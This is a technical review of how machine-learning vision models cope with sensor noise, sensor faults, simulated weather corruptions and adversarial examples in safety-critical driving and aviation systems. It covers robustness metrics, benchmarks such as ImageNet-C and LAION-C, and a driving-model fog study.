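# Robustness of machine-learning models to sensor noise, sensor faults and adversarial inputs in safety-critical systems

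## Definitions of noise, faults and deliberate perturbations

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep performing well when its inputs change. It matters most when those inputs come from physical sensors and a wrong output can injure someone, as when a car uses a camera to decide when to brake or an aircraft uses one to follow a runway centre line. Rain, dirt, electronic noise, a broken cable or a deliberately placed sticker can all change the model's inputs. Engineers need separate terms for these changes because they differ in how often they occur and how they can be remedied.

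A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm sets the parameters so that the function's outputs match the known answers in a collection of examples, the training data. Inference is the use of the trained model on new inputs, and operational data are the inputs it receives in service. A camera image enters the model as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. A classifier turns that list into a category, such as "stop sign", and a regression model turns it into a quantity, such as the distance from the centre line.

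Learned components lack the written specification that developers of conventional safety software prepare before the code and check it against. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, the US National Academies (2025) point out that the training examples are in effect the specification, and that it is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible camera image. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between training examples should produce an output between their labels.

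That assumption is weakest under distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of operational inputs and that of the training data. The National Academies trace it to three causes. The training data may leave out part of the operational design domain, meaning the road types, weather and light for which the designers intend the system. Developers may have trained the model on simulated scenes that differ from real ones. Or the mix of situations may change, and cases that were rare in training become common, as when a veterans' hospital adopts an imaging model trained on data from a university hospital's patients. This last change harms performance because training minimises average error, and an algorithm can lower the average by giving up accuracy on rare cases.

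*Model Monitoring and Robustness of In-Use Machine Learning Models* (Khademi, Hopka and Upadhyay, 2023) gives the usual formal distinction between covariate shift and label shift, where x is an input and y is its correct answer. In covariate shift, the distribution P(x) changes while P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. For example, fog changes the image of a stop sign but not its correct label. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same, as when a car moves to a city that has more cyclists but where cyclists look the same.

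A perturbation is any change to one input relative to what a clean, working sensor would have delivered. Perturbing enough inputs causes covariate shift, but shift can also occur with perfect sensors, for example when a new type of vehicle appears in clear daylight. Cleaning or filtering cannot help in that case.

### Four causes of a changed input

*AFE 87* (2020), the report of an Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) project with members from Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, separates intentional changes to an input from those that arise in normal operation. It divides the unintentional changes into minor variation caused by sensor noise, major variation caused by degraded or failed sensors, and inputs from new operating conditions. It is useful to separate degraded sensors from failed ones too, which gives four unintentional causes of perturbation.

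Sensor noise is the random variation that a working sensor adds to every measurement. For example, two frames from a fixed camera differ slightly even when nothing in the scene moves. Because this variation is always present, engineers can measure it on a test bench and describe it with a probability distribution, often a Gaussian (bell-shaped) one with standard deviation σ that is independent from pixel to pixel. Based on this distribution, they can average or filter the readings, add the same noise to the training data, and measure the remaining error rate.

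A degraded sensor still works but delivers less information, as when a camera faces low sun, dirt covers a lens, or a lidar (a laser range sensor) operates in heavy snow. The AVSI engineers also include scratched lenses, poor calibration and ageing. Independent noise is a bad model for these conditions. Glare, for example, lasts for seconds or minutes, covers neighbouring pixels together and may reach every camera that faces the same way, so averaging a few frames does not remove it. It is more useful to estimate the probability of the condition (how many hours of fog, in which region and season) and the error rate given that condition. Designers can collect training data in fog, exclude fog from the operational design domain, or add an input monitor, a component that judges whether the input is good enough for the model's output to be relied on. Changing the vehicle's behaviour can also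 help. The National Academies suggest that if the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer, which may make the object recognisable.

Invalid data no longer reflect the world because a sensor or data link has failed. Examples are a frozen frame, a missing channel and a value stuck at its maximum. Reliability engineers describe such faults by listing the failure modes and the rate of each, in failures per million hours. The first task is to detect the fault, using time stamps, range checks or a comparison with another sensor, and then to discard the input and switch to a fallback. Making the model more tolerant is often the wrong aim, because a frozen image can look normal. If the image shows an empty road, a good classifier will correctly label it as empty even while a pedestrian steps out in front of the car.

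A deliberate perturbation is a change that a person makes to the input or the scene to alter the model's output. A failure rate can't describe it, because the person can study the model, or a similar one, before choosing the change, and can repeat whatever works. An input that random variation would almost never produce may therefore turn up on every attempt. Analysts replace the probability distribution with a perturbation set, which describes everything the attacker can do. The set might contain, for instance, every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a stated amount. Remedies include training on worst-case inputs, proofs that cover the whole set, and ordinary security around sensors and data links. The AVSI engineers also discuss poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Poisoning is a different problem because the input at inference may be clean.

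Test engineers usually apply an artificial change that represents the physical cause instead of reproducing the cause. Awadid and Robert's *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* describes tools from the French research programme Confiance.ai that use Gaussian noise to represent electrical noise, blur to represent camera vibration, and lost pixels, columns or lines to represent a failing sensor. This links each test to a hazard, although blurring a photograph only approximates the effect of a shaking camera.

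The AVSI engineers argue that the source of a variation is largely irrelevant to robustness, since a system that is highly sensitive to its inputs will be unsafe either way. This must be true for one fixed model and one altered image, because the model returns the same output regardless of who or what altered the pixels. But the cause matters when estimating how often that image will occur or deciding what to do about it.

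An adversarial example is an input found by searching for a small change that makes the model err. The searcher may be the manufacturer rather than an attacker. The National Academies want verification teams to test every learned component in this way, and note that optimisation methods can design the attacks automatically. A company that expects nobody to tamper with its camera may still run the search, because the search can find failures that a very large random sample would miss. A successful search proves that a failing input exists, but does not estimate how often that input will occur in service.

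### Average error and worst-case error

These two kinds of knowledge correspond to two formulas. Let f be the model, (x, y) a clean input and its correct answer sampled from the operational distribution D, and δ a perturbation.

Where the perturbations follow a known distribution Q, the natural measure is the expected error, the probability that the model errs on a random input with a random perturbation:

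Expected error = P[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ], for (x, y) from D and δ from Q

Where the perturbation may be anything in a set S, the measure is the worst-case error, the share of inputs for which at least one perturbation in the set causes an error:

Worst-case error = P[ f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ in S ], for (x, y) from D

One minus the expected error is the model's corruption robustness. One minus the worst-case error is its adversarial robustness, or robust accuracy. (For a regression model, replace "≠ y" with "further from y than a stated tolerance".)

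Expected error and worst-case error can differ greatly for the same model and the same perturbations. Suppose that for every test image, one in a thousand of the permitted changes causes an error. If all the changes are equally likely, the expected error is 0.1 per cent. The worst-case error is 100 per cent, because every image has at least one permitted change that causes an error. A safety engineer needs the expected error to assess random noise and the worst-case error to assess an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

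When Q produces only perturbations inside S, the expected error under Q cannot exceed the worst-case error over S. Published tests seldom meet this condition, because researchers tend to choose S as a set of nearly invisible changes and Q as clearly visible noise, blur or fog. A model with excellent robust accuracy may therefore still do badly in fog.

Expected error and worst-case error also require different evidence. Random sampling estimates the expected error with a known margin. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Successive video frames are not independent trials. A failed search for a harmful perturbation gives no upper bound on the worst-case error, since a better search might have succeeded. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, but only a proof gives a lower bound. The National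 Academies note that the available proof methods cover narrow classes of attack and do not scale to large networks.

### Stability, correctness and the content of a robustness claim

Both formulas compare the output with the correct answer, but many definitions of robustness do not. Under the AVSI definition, a classifier is robust at x if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ of size at most ε, and a regression model is robust if its output changes by no more than a stated tolerance under the same perturbations. Neither condition includes the correct answer y, so both define stability, which a model can have without being correct. For example, a classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign under every perturbation in the set meets the AVSI definition.

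Perfect stability is undesirable because, as the AVSI engineers observe, only a classifier that always gives the same answer is stable at every possible input. Any useful classifier has a decision boundary, where its output switches from one class to another, and inputs right beside that boundary are unstable. A stability claim for a useful classifier can therefore hold only around particular inputs. A regression model can be too stable as well. A steering network that hardly responds to noise may also hardly respond when the aircraft drifts.

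Robustness scores based on ratios can hide low accuracy. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) describes a score that divides accuracy on perturbed data by accuracy on clean data. A model that falls from 95 to 90 per cent scores 0.95, while one that stays at 60 per cent scores 1.0 despite being less accurate on both clean and perturbed data.

Ben Braiek and Khomh hold that a claim of robustness means little without a stated domain of input changes and a stated tolerance, which will be stricter for clinical decisions than for a spam filter. Awadid and Robert write the requirement in a similar way, as a maximum tolerable deviation in the model's behaviour at a given intensity of perturbation. Because the evidence usually comes from a finite sample, a usable claim needs some further detail. Its author should state:

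- the inputs covered, such as daytime motorway images from one camera model;
- the perturbations, with their type, size and either a distribution or a set;
- the tolerated change in output, measured against the clean output (stability) or the correct answer (correctness);
- the pass rate, meaning the share of inputs that must stay within the tolerance;
- the statistical confidence in that pass rate, or the fact that it comes from a proof.

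This invented claim meets the list: on daytime runway images from this camera, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the estimated offset is within half a metre of the true offset for at least 99.9 per cent of images, at 95 per cent confidence. If any one part were missing, two laboratories could test the claim honestly and reach different conclusions.

Perturbations have to be described very exactly, because a difference that a person can hardly see can greatly change a model's accuracy. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an image classifier on photographs with severe Gaussian noise. The classifier was 57 per cent accurate when they added the noise in the computer's memory, but 10 per cent accurate on the benchmark's published copies, which its makers had saved as compressed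 JPEG files.

"Confidence" can refer to a single prediction or to a test result. Khademi and colleagues ask developers to report a model's confidence along with its performance, and by confidence they mean how strongly the model favours its answer on one image. A model can be 99 per cent confident in this sense and still be wrong. Statistical confidence in a pass rate, by contrast, depends on the size of the test.

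### A linear example with 10,000 inputs

The average and worst cases differ so much mostly because the model has many inputs. A simple example is a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the products to get a score, and labels the image a stop sign if the score is above zero. For one particular image the score is 0.5, so the decision has a margin of 0.5.

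If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.02, each change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and most of these movements cancel. The standard deviation of their sum is √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. The sum would have to be 25 standard deviations from its mean to use up the margin, and in practice that never happens.

The signs can also be chosen to match the weights, so that every input with a positive weight falls by 0.02 and every input with a negative weight rises by 0.02. The effects then add up without cancelling, and the score falls by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0, from 0.5 to −1.5, which flips the decision. Changes of just over 0.005 per input would have been enough.

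Each input changed by the same amount in both experiments. With n inputs, the effect of random changes grows like √n and the effect of aligned changes grows like n, so aligned changes have √n times the effect. That is a factor of 100 here, and 1,000 for an image that contains a million numbers.

### How researchers found and explained adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep networks and named adversarial examples. For a correctly classified image, they looked for the smallest change, measured by its overall length, that would make the network output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They couldn't solve this exactly for a neural network, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error on the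 wrong label, adjusting the weighting to make the change as small as they could. The method worked on every sample they tried. It made AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, label unrelated pictures as ostriches, with a typical change per pixel of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also compared changes found by search with random noise. On handwritten digits, one small network misclassified every digit under searched changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused that network no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5 per cent of the digits. The small network also misclassified 20.3 per cent of the examples built against a somewhat larger network, and some examples worked against networks trained on separate data. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target model.

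Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the input space that random sampling rarely hits, and others attributed them to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is enough to produce them. If each of n inputs changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by ε × m × n. This calculation gives the figure of 2.0 above. Deep networks are not linear overall, but designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train.

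The explanation led to a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, and then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it. (Later attacks repeat this step many times.) With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a maxout network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. The success of a one-step method derived from a linear approximation is decent evidence for the linear explanation, though it does not show that every adversarial example arises in this way.

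Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether noise could serve as a defence. A model trained with random changes of ±ε to each pixel still had an error rate of 86.2 per cent under attack, compared with 17.9 per cent for one trained on adversarial examples. The weak effect of noise fits the linear picture, since random changes of that size hardly move the score and so give the training algorithm almost nothing to correct.

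### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Later work quantified the gap between random and worst-case changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the distance from an input to the decision boundary with the distance in a random direction at which the label changes. With d input dimensions, the second distance is about √d times the first. They proved this for linear classifiers and for non-linear ones whose boundary is flat enough. For a random direction, this means that the boundary's curvature multiplied by the distance to it must be no more than a constant divided by d. They also considered an attacker who controls only a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions, for whom the factor is √(d/m). If the subspace has 1 per cent of the input's dimensions, the attacker can find an error at about ten times the minimum distance, which may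 still be too small to notice. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same √d scaling for these two noise models, assuming a linear classifier with random weights, and found that the predictions held well for deep image classifiers.

Ford and colleagues ran the argument in the other direction, from an error rate in noise to the distance of the nearest error. For a linear classifier the step is short. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the decision, and that part is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ. An error occurs when it exceeds the distance to the boundary. If μ is the error rate, then

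distance to the nearest error = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so that Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. A linear model that errs on 1 per cent of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1 therefore has an error at distance 0.23. For the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 collection, which have 3,072 inputs each, a typical noisy copy lies at distance 5.54 from the original. An error rate of only 1 per cent among those distant copies implies an error more than 20 times closer.

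By the same formula, the distance to the nearest error grows slowly as performance in noise improves. Cutting the error rate at σ = 0.1 from one in a hundred to one in a million increases that distance only from 0.23 to about 0.48. A model could therefore pass a demanding noise test and still have errors very close to ordinary inputs.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the relation held for several of them. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1 per cent error rate, then searched for the nearest error with an iterative gradient attack. Most images lay close to the linear prediction. An error found by random noise and one found by the attack belonged to the same connected region in two-dimensional slices through the input space. That region looked more like one side of a plane than an isolated pocket. They concluded that nearby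 adversarial examples are unsurprising given how often these networks fail in noise.

One part of the argument is a theorem that holds for any model. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, and μ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ). The theorem does not bound the distance from the clean image, which is the distance most people have in mind when they discuss adversarial examples. For that distance, the relation is an empirical pattern with visible scatter. For one CIFAR-10 image, the linear model predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. For one ImageNet photograph, the linear model predicted an error at 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.

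Training can further weaken the link between robustness to noise and robustness to small worst-case changes. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples departed most from the linear prediction, with its nearest errors further away than its performance in noise implied. Adversarial training made a network for handwritten digits more robust to small worst-case changes but no more robust to noise. Training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to small worst-case changes, which seems to contradict the earlier result of Goodfellow and colleagues. The size of the noise probably explains the difference. Ford and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.4, far larger per pixel than the attacks they tested against, whereas the earlier experiment used noise of the same size as the attack. In many dimensions, noise must be much larger than an attack to reach the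 same boundary.

The relation is also specific to Gaussian noise. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 55 per cent accurate, compared with about 85 per cent for the same network with ordinary training. It was also less accurate than the ordinary network in severe fog. Adversarial training had moved the nearest error further away but made the network less reliable in conditions that a car's camera will encounter, so neither a noise test nor an adversarial test can replace a test in fog.

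## Corruption tests on camera images, from ImageNet-C to driving models

Testing a model in fog requires labelled foggy images, which are slow and costly to collect. Researchers therefore often add simulated fog to clear photographs that are already labelled. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard collection of images corrupted in this way. It measures robustness to corruptions like these, not to worst-case inputs.

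### How ImageNet-C works

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich took its validation images, which are not used to train classifiers, and applied 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, making 75 altered versions of each image.

| Group | Corruptions | Physical or technical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
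| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, rapid approach to an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, stretching of small regions, enlargement of a small image, compression |

The levels of a corruption can range from hardly noticeable to nearly destroying the image. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within a level, for example by giving each image its own fog cloud. They ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and colour saturation) for development.

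Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. To make them comparable, the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of a reference model, AlexNet. For corruption c, let E(s) be the model's error rate at severity s and A(s) the error rate of AlexNet. Then

Corruption error for c = [E(1) + E(2) + E(3) + E(4) + E(5)] / [A(1) + A(2) + A(3) + A(4) + A(5)]

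The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

Suppose, using invented rates, that a model misclassifies 24, 30, 38, 50 and 68 per cent of foggy images, from the mildest level to the most severe, and AlexNet misclassifies 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent. The sums are 210 and 350, so the model's corruption error for fog is 210/350, or 60 per cent, meaning it makes 60 per cent as many errors as AlexNet. Its average error rate in fog is 42 per cent.

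A model can get a good score just by being more accurate on all images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts the error rate on clean images from every term. If the invented model misclassifies 10 per cent of clean images and AlexNet misclassifies 40 per cent, the relative score is (210 − 50)/(350 − 200), or 107 per cent. The model makes fewer errors in fog than AlexNet does, but fog reduces its accuracy slightly more. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a later measure with a similar purpose, called effective robustness. A curve fitted across many models predicts accuracy on altered data from accuracy on clean data, and a model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on altered data lies above that curve.

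None of these scores estimates how often a car's camera system will fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by its approximate frequency in the real world, but the mCE gives frosted glass the same weight as fog. It also weights the five severities equally. A model that erred on 42 per cent of images at every severity would also score 60 for fog, although it would make far fewer errors in the densest fog than the invented model, which erred on 68 per cent of those images.

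The scores also depend on how a laboratory prepares the images. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have processed ImageNet-C in slightly different ways. It reports the plain average error, which does not depend on AlexNet's figures, alongside the mCE. The JPEG compression of ImageNet-C images also made a large difference in Ford and colleagues' noise test.

### Scores from 2019 to 2025

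In the 2019 results, ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, had an mCE of 76.7. Its error rate on clean images was 23.9 per cent, against 43.5 per cent for AlexNet. Its relative score was 105.0, so its advantage on corrupted images came from its higher general accuracy. Larger networks did better on both scores. ResNeXt-101, the best of those tested, reached an mCE of 62.2 and a relative score of 80.1. Size may help less with other kinds of damage. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* reports that as mud covered more of the image in simulated street scenes, the smallest detectors degraded most, but the largest did little better than medium-sized ones.

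Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested whether predictions stay stable across sequences of images that change very slightly between frames. When the images gradually changed in scale, a smaller network, ResNet-18, changed its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6 per cent of the time. In video, this instability may make a detected object flicker in and out even though no single frame looks difficult.

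These scores are now mainly of historical interest because training data have changed. The 2019 classifiers learned from ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, whereas many later models learn from hundreds of millions of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions in one such collection, LAION-400M. They also measured how far each test set was from the LAION images using FID, a distance between the image features that a neural network extracts. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own new test set, LAION-C.

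LAION-C contains six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. The researchers rebuilt photographs as mosaics of other pictures, broke them into bent vertical lines, or covered them with stickers or geometric shapes. In other images, they shifted horizontal strips and added false colours, or changed the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. They reduced the task to 16 broad categories, such as "dog" or "car and truck", so that people could take the same test. The scores of the 58 vision models tested had levelled off on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but still differed widely on LAION-C.

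Li and colleagues treat the greater difficulty of LAION-C as one sign that it is further from the training data. This is weak evidence by itself, because a test can also be hard because its corruptions remove more information. The search and the feature distances are stronger evidence, although neither measures how much blurred and noisy pictures from the web contributed to any model's score.

The best models roughly matched the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory on mosaics, vertical lines and shifted strips, and did much better on the other three distortions. People still beat every model on the most severe vertical lines. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich called the classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman" on corrupted images, but that description is out of date for this task. The models and people still made different mistakes. Their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale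 where 0 is no better than chance and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. A driver who can see well through the windscreen therefore can't assume that the camera system can too.

Including fog in the training data is an advantage for a car maker, because the car will have to drive in fog. A high ImageNet-C score is still relevant evidence that a model trained this way can handle familiar corruptions, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will cope with conditions absent from its training data, which is what the benchmark originally tested.

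### Training on corrupted images

In early experiments, training a network on one type of image corruption did little to help it handle others. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that Vasiljevic and colleagues (2016) continued training a network on blurred images and found that training on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types. Training on several types could slightly lower performance. Geirhos and colleagues (2017) also found that training on specific corruptions did not generalise.

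Broader changes to the training images have worked better. Geirhos and colleagues later made extra training images by repainting photographs in different artistic styles, which alters the surface texture but keeps the shapes. Training a ResNet-50 on both the ordinary and the repainted photographs lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, even though the repainted images contained none of the benchmark's corruptions. The network probably improved because it came to rely less on fine texture, which noise and blur destroy first.

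Training on the same distortions used in the test produces much larger gains. Li and colleagues continued training a large model on more than 336,000 images with the six LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent on vertical lines and from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent on stickers, while falling only from 99.8 to 99.2 per cent on clean images. They ran this experiment to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to be classified, and they suspect that the model learned cues that people do not use. We cannot tell from this experiment whether the training would help with a distortion outside those six.

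Clean accuracy can fall by more than this. *Defending Object Detection Models Against Image Distortions* (2024) describes reduced performance on clean images as one of two main drawbacks of adding noise or other distortions to the training data.

A developer who expects fog should therefore train the model on fog, but should not use fog images from the same generator to judge its general robustness. Corruptions kept out of training give at least a partial test of how the model handles ones it hasn't seen.

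### Haze and defocus in person detectors

The fog in ImageNet-C is a computed cloud pattern that takes no account of how far away each object is. Real haze hides distant objects more. In the standard scattering model, the colour that reaches the camera from an object at distance d is

observed colour = t × true colour + (1 − t) × haze colour, with t = e^(−βd)

where β is the density of the haze. If visibility is 100 metres, meaning that 5 per cent of the contrast remains at that distance, then β is about 0.03 per metre. A person 10 metres away keeps about 74 per cent of the contrast, and a person 50 metres away only 22 per cent. A filter that reduces contrast equally across the image will be wrong for at least one of them. Defocus also depends on distance, because a lens blurs objects more the further they are from the plane of focus.

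Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, used stereo images to compute haze and defocus, which vary with distance. Two cameras side by side see an object at slightly different positions, and the size of the difference gives its distance. The researchers tested several leading person detectors with haze, defocus and simpler changes. Their employer, the National Robotics Engineering Center at Carnegie Mellon University, had already published suitable data. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* describes this labelled stereo video of people in orange and apple orchards, filmed from a tractor and a pickup truck.

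Performance sometimes collapsed after changes that a person could barely perceive. A detector draws a box around each possible person and gives the box a score between 0 and 1, and the designer chooses a threshold above which the box counts as a detection. Lowering the threshold finds more people but also produces more false alarms. Pezzementi and colleagues show images in which moderate blur or haze lowered the score that the MS-CNN detector gave to a real person. To keep detecting that person, the designer would have had to accept between 1,000 and 100,000 times as many false alarms per image. If the original threshold gave one false alarm in 10,000 images, the new one would give between one in ten images and ten in every image. A vehicle could not brake for all of these, so in practice the detector would miss the person.

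The researchers picked these images because they showed the largest changes, so the images can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. They do show that a small visible change can greatly affect a detector, even when nobody has searched for a worst-case pattern of pixels. The result may also depend on what is behind the person. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018), who worked on the haze tests, showed detectors missing one person in front of a dark vehicle and another next to a light pole. A detection rate averaged over many backgrounds would barely reveal such a dependence.

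### Changed paths and explanations in a driving model

A missed detection matters only if it changes what the vehicle does. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) therefore measured the path planned by a complete driving model, Alpamayo R1. It is a vision-language-action model, which means it produces both text and movements. It has ten billion parameters and receives images from several cameras along with the car's recent motion. It outputs 64 points for the car to pass through over the next 6.4 seconds and a short explanation, such as "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead".

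Priyadershi and Frtunikj, both of NVIDIA, ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving sequences, first with clean images and then under eight perturbations. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 10, 30, 50 and 70, evidently on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale. They also multiplied the brightness by 0.4 or 1.6, and used a scattering model to simulate light haze (about 500 metres' visibility) and dense fog (about 100 metres'). Every camera received the same perturbation, and no test covered a camera that drops out or freezes.

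The main measure of accuracy was the average distance between the planned points and the car's recorded path. Each planned path was also compared with the one the model had planned from the clean images.

| Condition | Average error (m) | Paths that moved by more than "5 m" | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 | – | – |
| Noise, 10 | 2.01 | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Light fog | 2.06 | 18.1% | 16.9% |
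| Bright | 2.06 | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Dark | 2.06 | 51.7% | 39.0% |
| Noise, 30 | 2.07 | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 | 47.3% | 33.8% |
| Noise, 50 | 2.16 | 61.0% | 45.4% |
| Noise, 70 | 2.30 | 70.6% | 52.7% |

A small increase in average error can hide large errors on individual paths. The model looks robust on average, since even the heaviest noise adds only 0.30 metres, or 15 per cent, and the error stays well below the 6.32 metres that results from assuming the car continues straight at its current speed. If every path were 0.30 metres worse, the car would usually still fit within its lane. But the average would rise by the same amount if 97 per cent of the paths stayed the same and 3 per cent became 10 metres worse, and some of those could end in a collision. Large changes can also cancel in the average if some paths move closer to the recorded path and others move further away.

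In darkness, the average error rose by only about 0.06 metres, a change too small to distinguish from chance, yet about half of the paths moved by more than the "5 m" threshold. This suggests that larger errors on some paths were offset by smaller errors on others.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj define a path's deviation as the square root of the sum of the squared distances at all 64 points, so a path can reach the 5-metre threshold with a much smaller shift at each point. If every point moves by the same amount, that shift is 5/√64, or about 0.6 metres. If the shift grows steadily from zero, it reaches about 1.1 metres at the last point. They describe the threshold as enough for a car to leave its lane and cross others at motorway speed, but this does not follow from their definition. The 70.6 per cent is the share of paths that changed noticeably under heavy noise, and some of those paths may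 have improved.

The experiment could not show how many of the planned paths led to a collision or off the road, because it used recorded sequences, in which the model's plan does not affect what the cameras see next. The breakdown by type of scene is more relevant to safety. Error rose by up to 0.36 metres at stop signals and 0.34 metres when following another vehicle, compared with 0.14 metres for overtaking in heavy noise. Following another vehicle had the lowest error with clean images, at 1.75 metres, so a developer who looked only at clean performance would have had the least reason to worry about it.

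Another way to avoid averaging is to find the intensity at which a model fails. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) increase the intensity of synthetic bad weather step by step until a driving detector fails. A developer could compare that intensity with the weather limits in the operational design domain, which is impossible with an mCE.

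The model's explanations changed more often than the average error would suggest. In one sequence under heavy noise, the instruction changed from keeping a distance from the car in front to staying in the lane, on the grounds that nothing needed attention. The wording was just as confident when the images were bad. The average deviation was 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed. By the calculation above, these correspond to typical shifts of about 0.5 and 2.7 metres per point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted any changed word as a change, but report that 98.9 per cent of the changes involved an action or an object.

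The link between explanation and path does not show that one causes the other, as the researchers acknowledge, since both may depend on the same damaged image features. Some of the changes may also come from randomness in the model's word selection rather than from the damage. Although the researchers reset the random seed before each run, a trivial change in the image can still change which of two almost equally likely words is selected. Several clean runs with different seeds would show how often the explanation and path change without any perturbation.

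Priyadershi and Frtunikj also considered using a changed explanation as an alarm. In the mildest noise, it caught 78.7 per cent of deviations above the threshold and gave a false alarm in 4.1 per cent of the other cases. It was least reliable in the heaviest noise, where it caught 63.3 per cent and the false alarm rate was 27.1 per cent. The alarm also needs a clean copy of the same image for comparison, which a car driving in fog would not have. They suggest comparing the explanations for successive frames instead, but have not tested this. Speed is also an obstacle, because the model took 8 to 15 seconds on a data-centre processor to produce a plan covering 6.4 seconds.

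Filtering the images before they reached the model hardly helped. Six standard filters reduced the average deviation by 0.3 to 0.7 metres, which was not statistically significant. The filters seemed to help when the deviation was above 30 metres and to do harm when it was below 10 metres. But if deviations vary from run to run, part of that pattern would appear even with a useless filter, because cases picked for a very high or low deviation tend to be closer to the average the next time. Hendrycks and Dietterich did get a small benefit from a filter that evens out contrast, which lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 74.5 after further training on images processed in the same way.

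### Synthetic corruptions and real weather

All these tests use simulated corruptions, which differ from real fog and other real conditions. Priyadershi and Frtunikj point out that they altered each frame independently, whereas real degradation persists from frame to frame, and that they left out distortions and noise specific to particular cameras. Their lighting tests are even less realistic. A real camera in the dark compensates with a longer exposure or more amplification, so its image may be brighter than the simulated one but more blurred or noisy. Low sun, which is relevant to the US investigation of Tesla's cameras, washes out part of an image and can leave the rest dark. The "bright" condition multiplies every pixel by 1.6, which does neither, so its small effect is weak evidence that the models can handle glare.

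The documentation of NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*, part of a software toolkit for testing vision models, says that the module uses a depth map but does not attempt full atmospheric physics, and presents it as a tool for early screening. In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan argue that the gap between simulation and reality also makes results from entirely simulated worlds less valid, but that the cost of labelling real images keeps hand-made test sets small.

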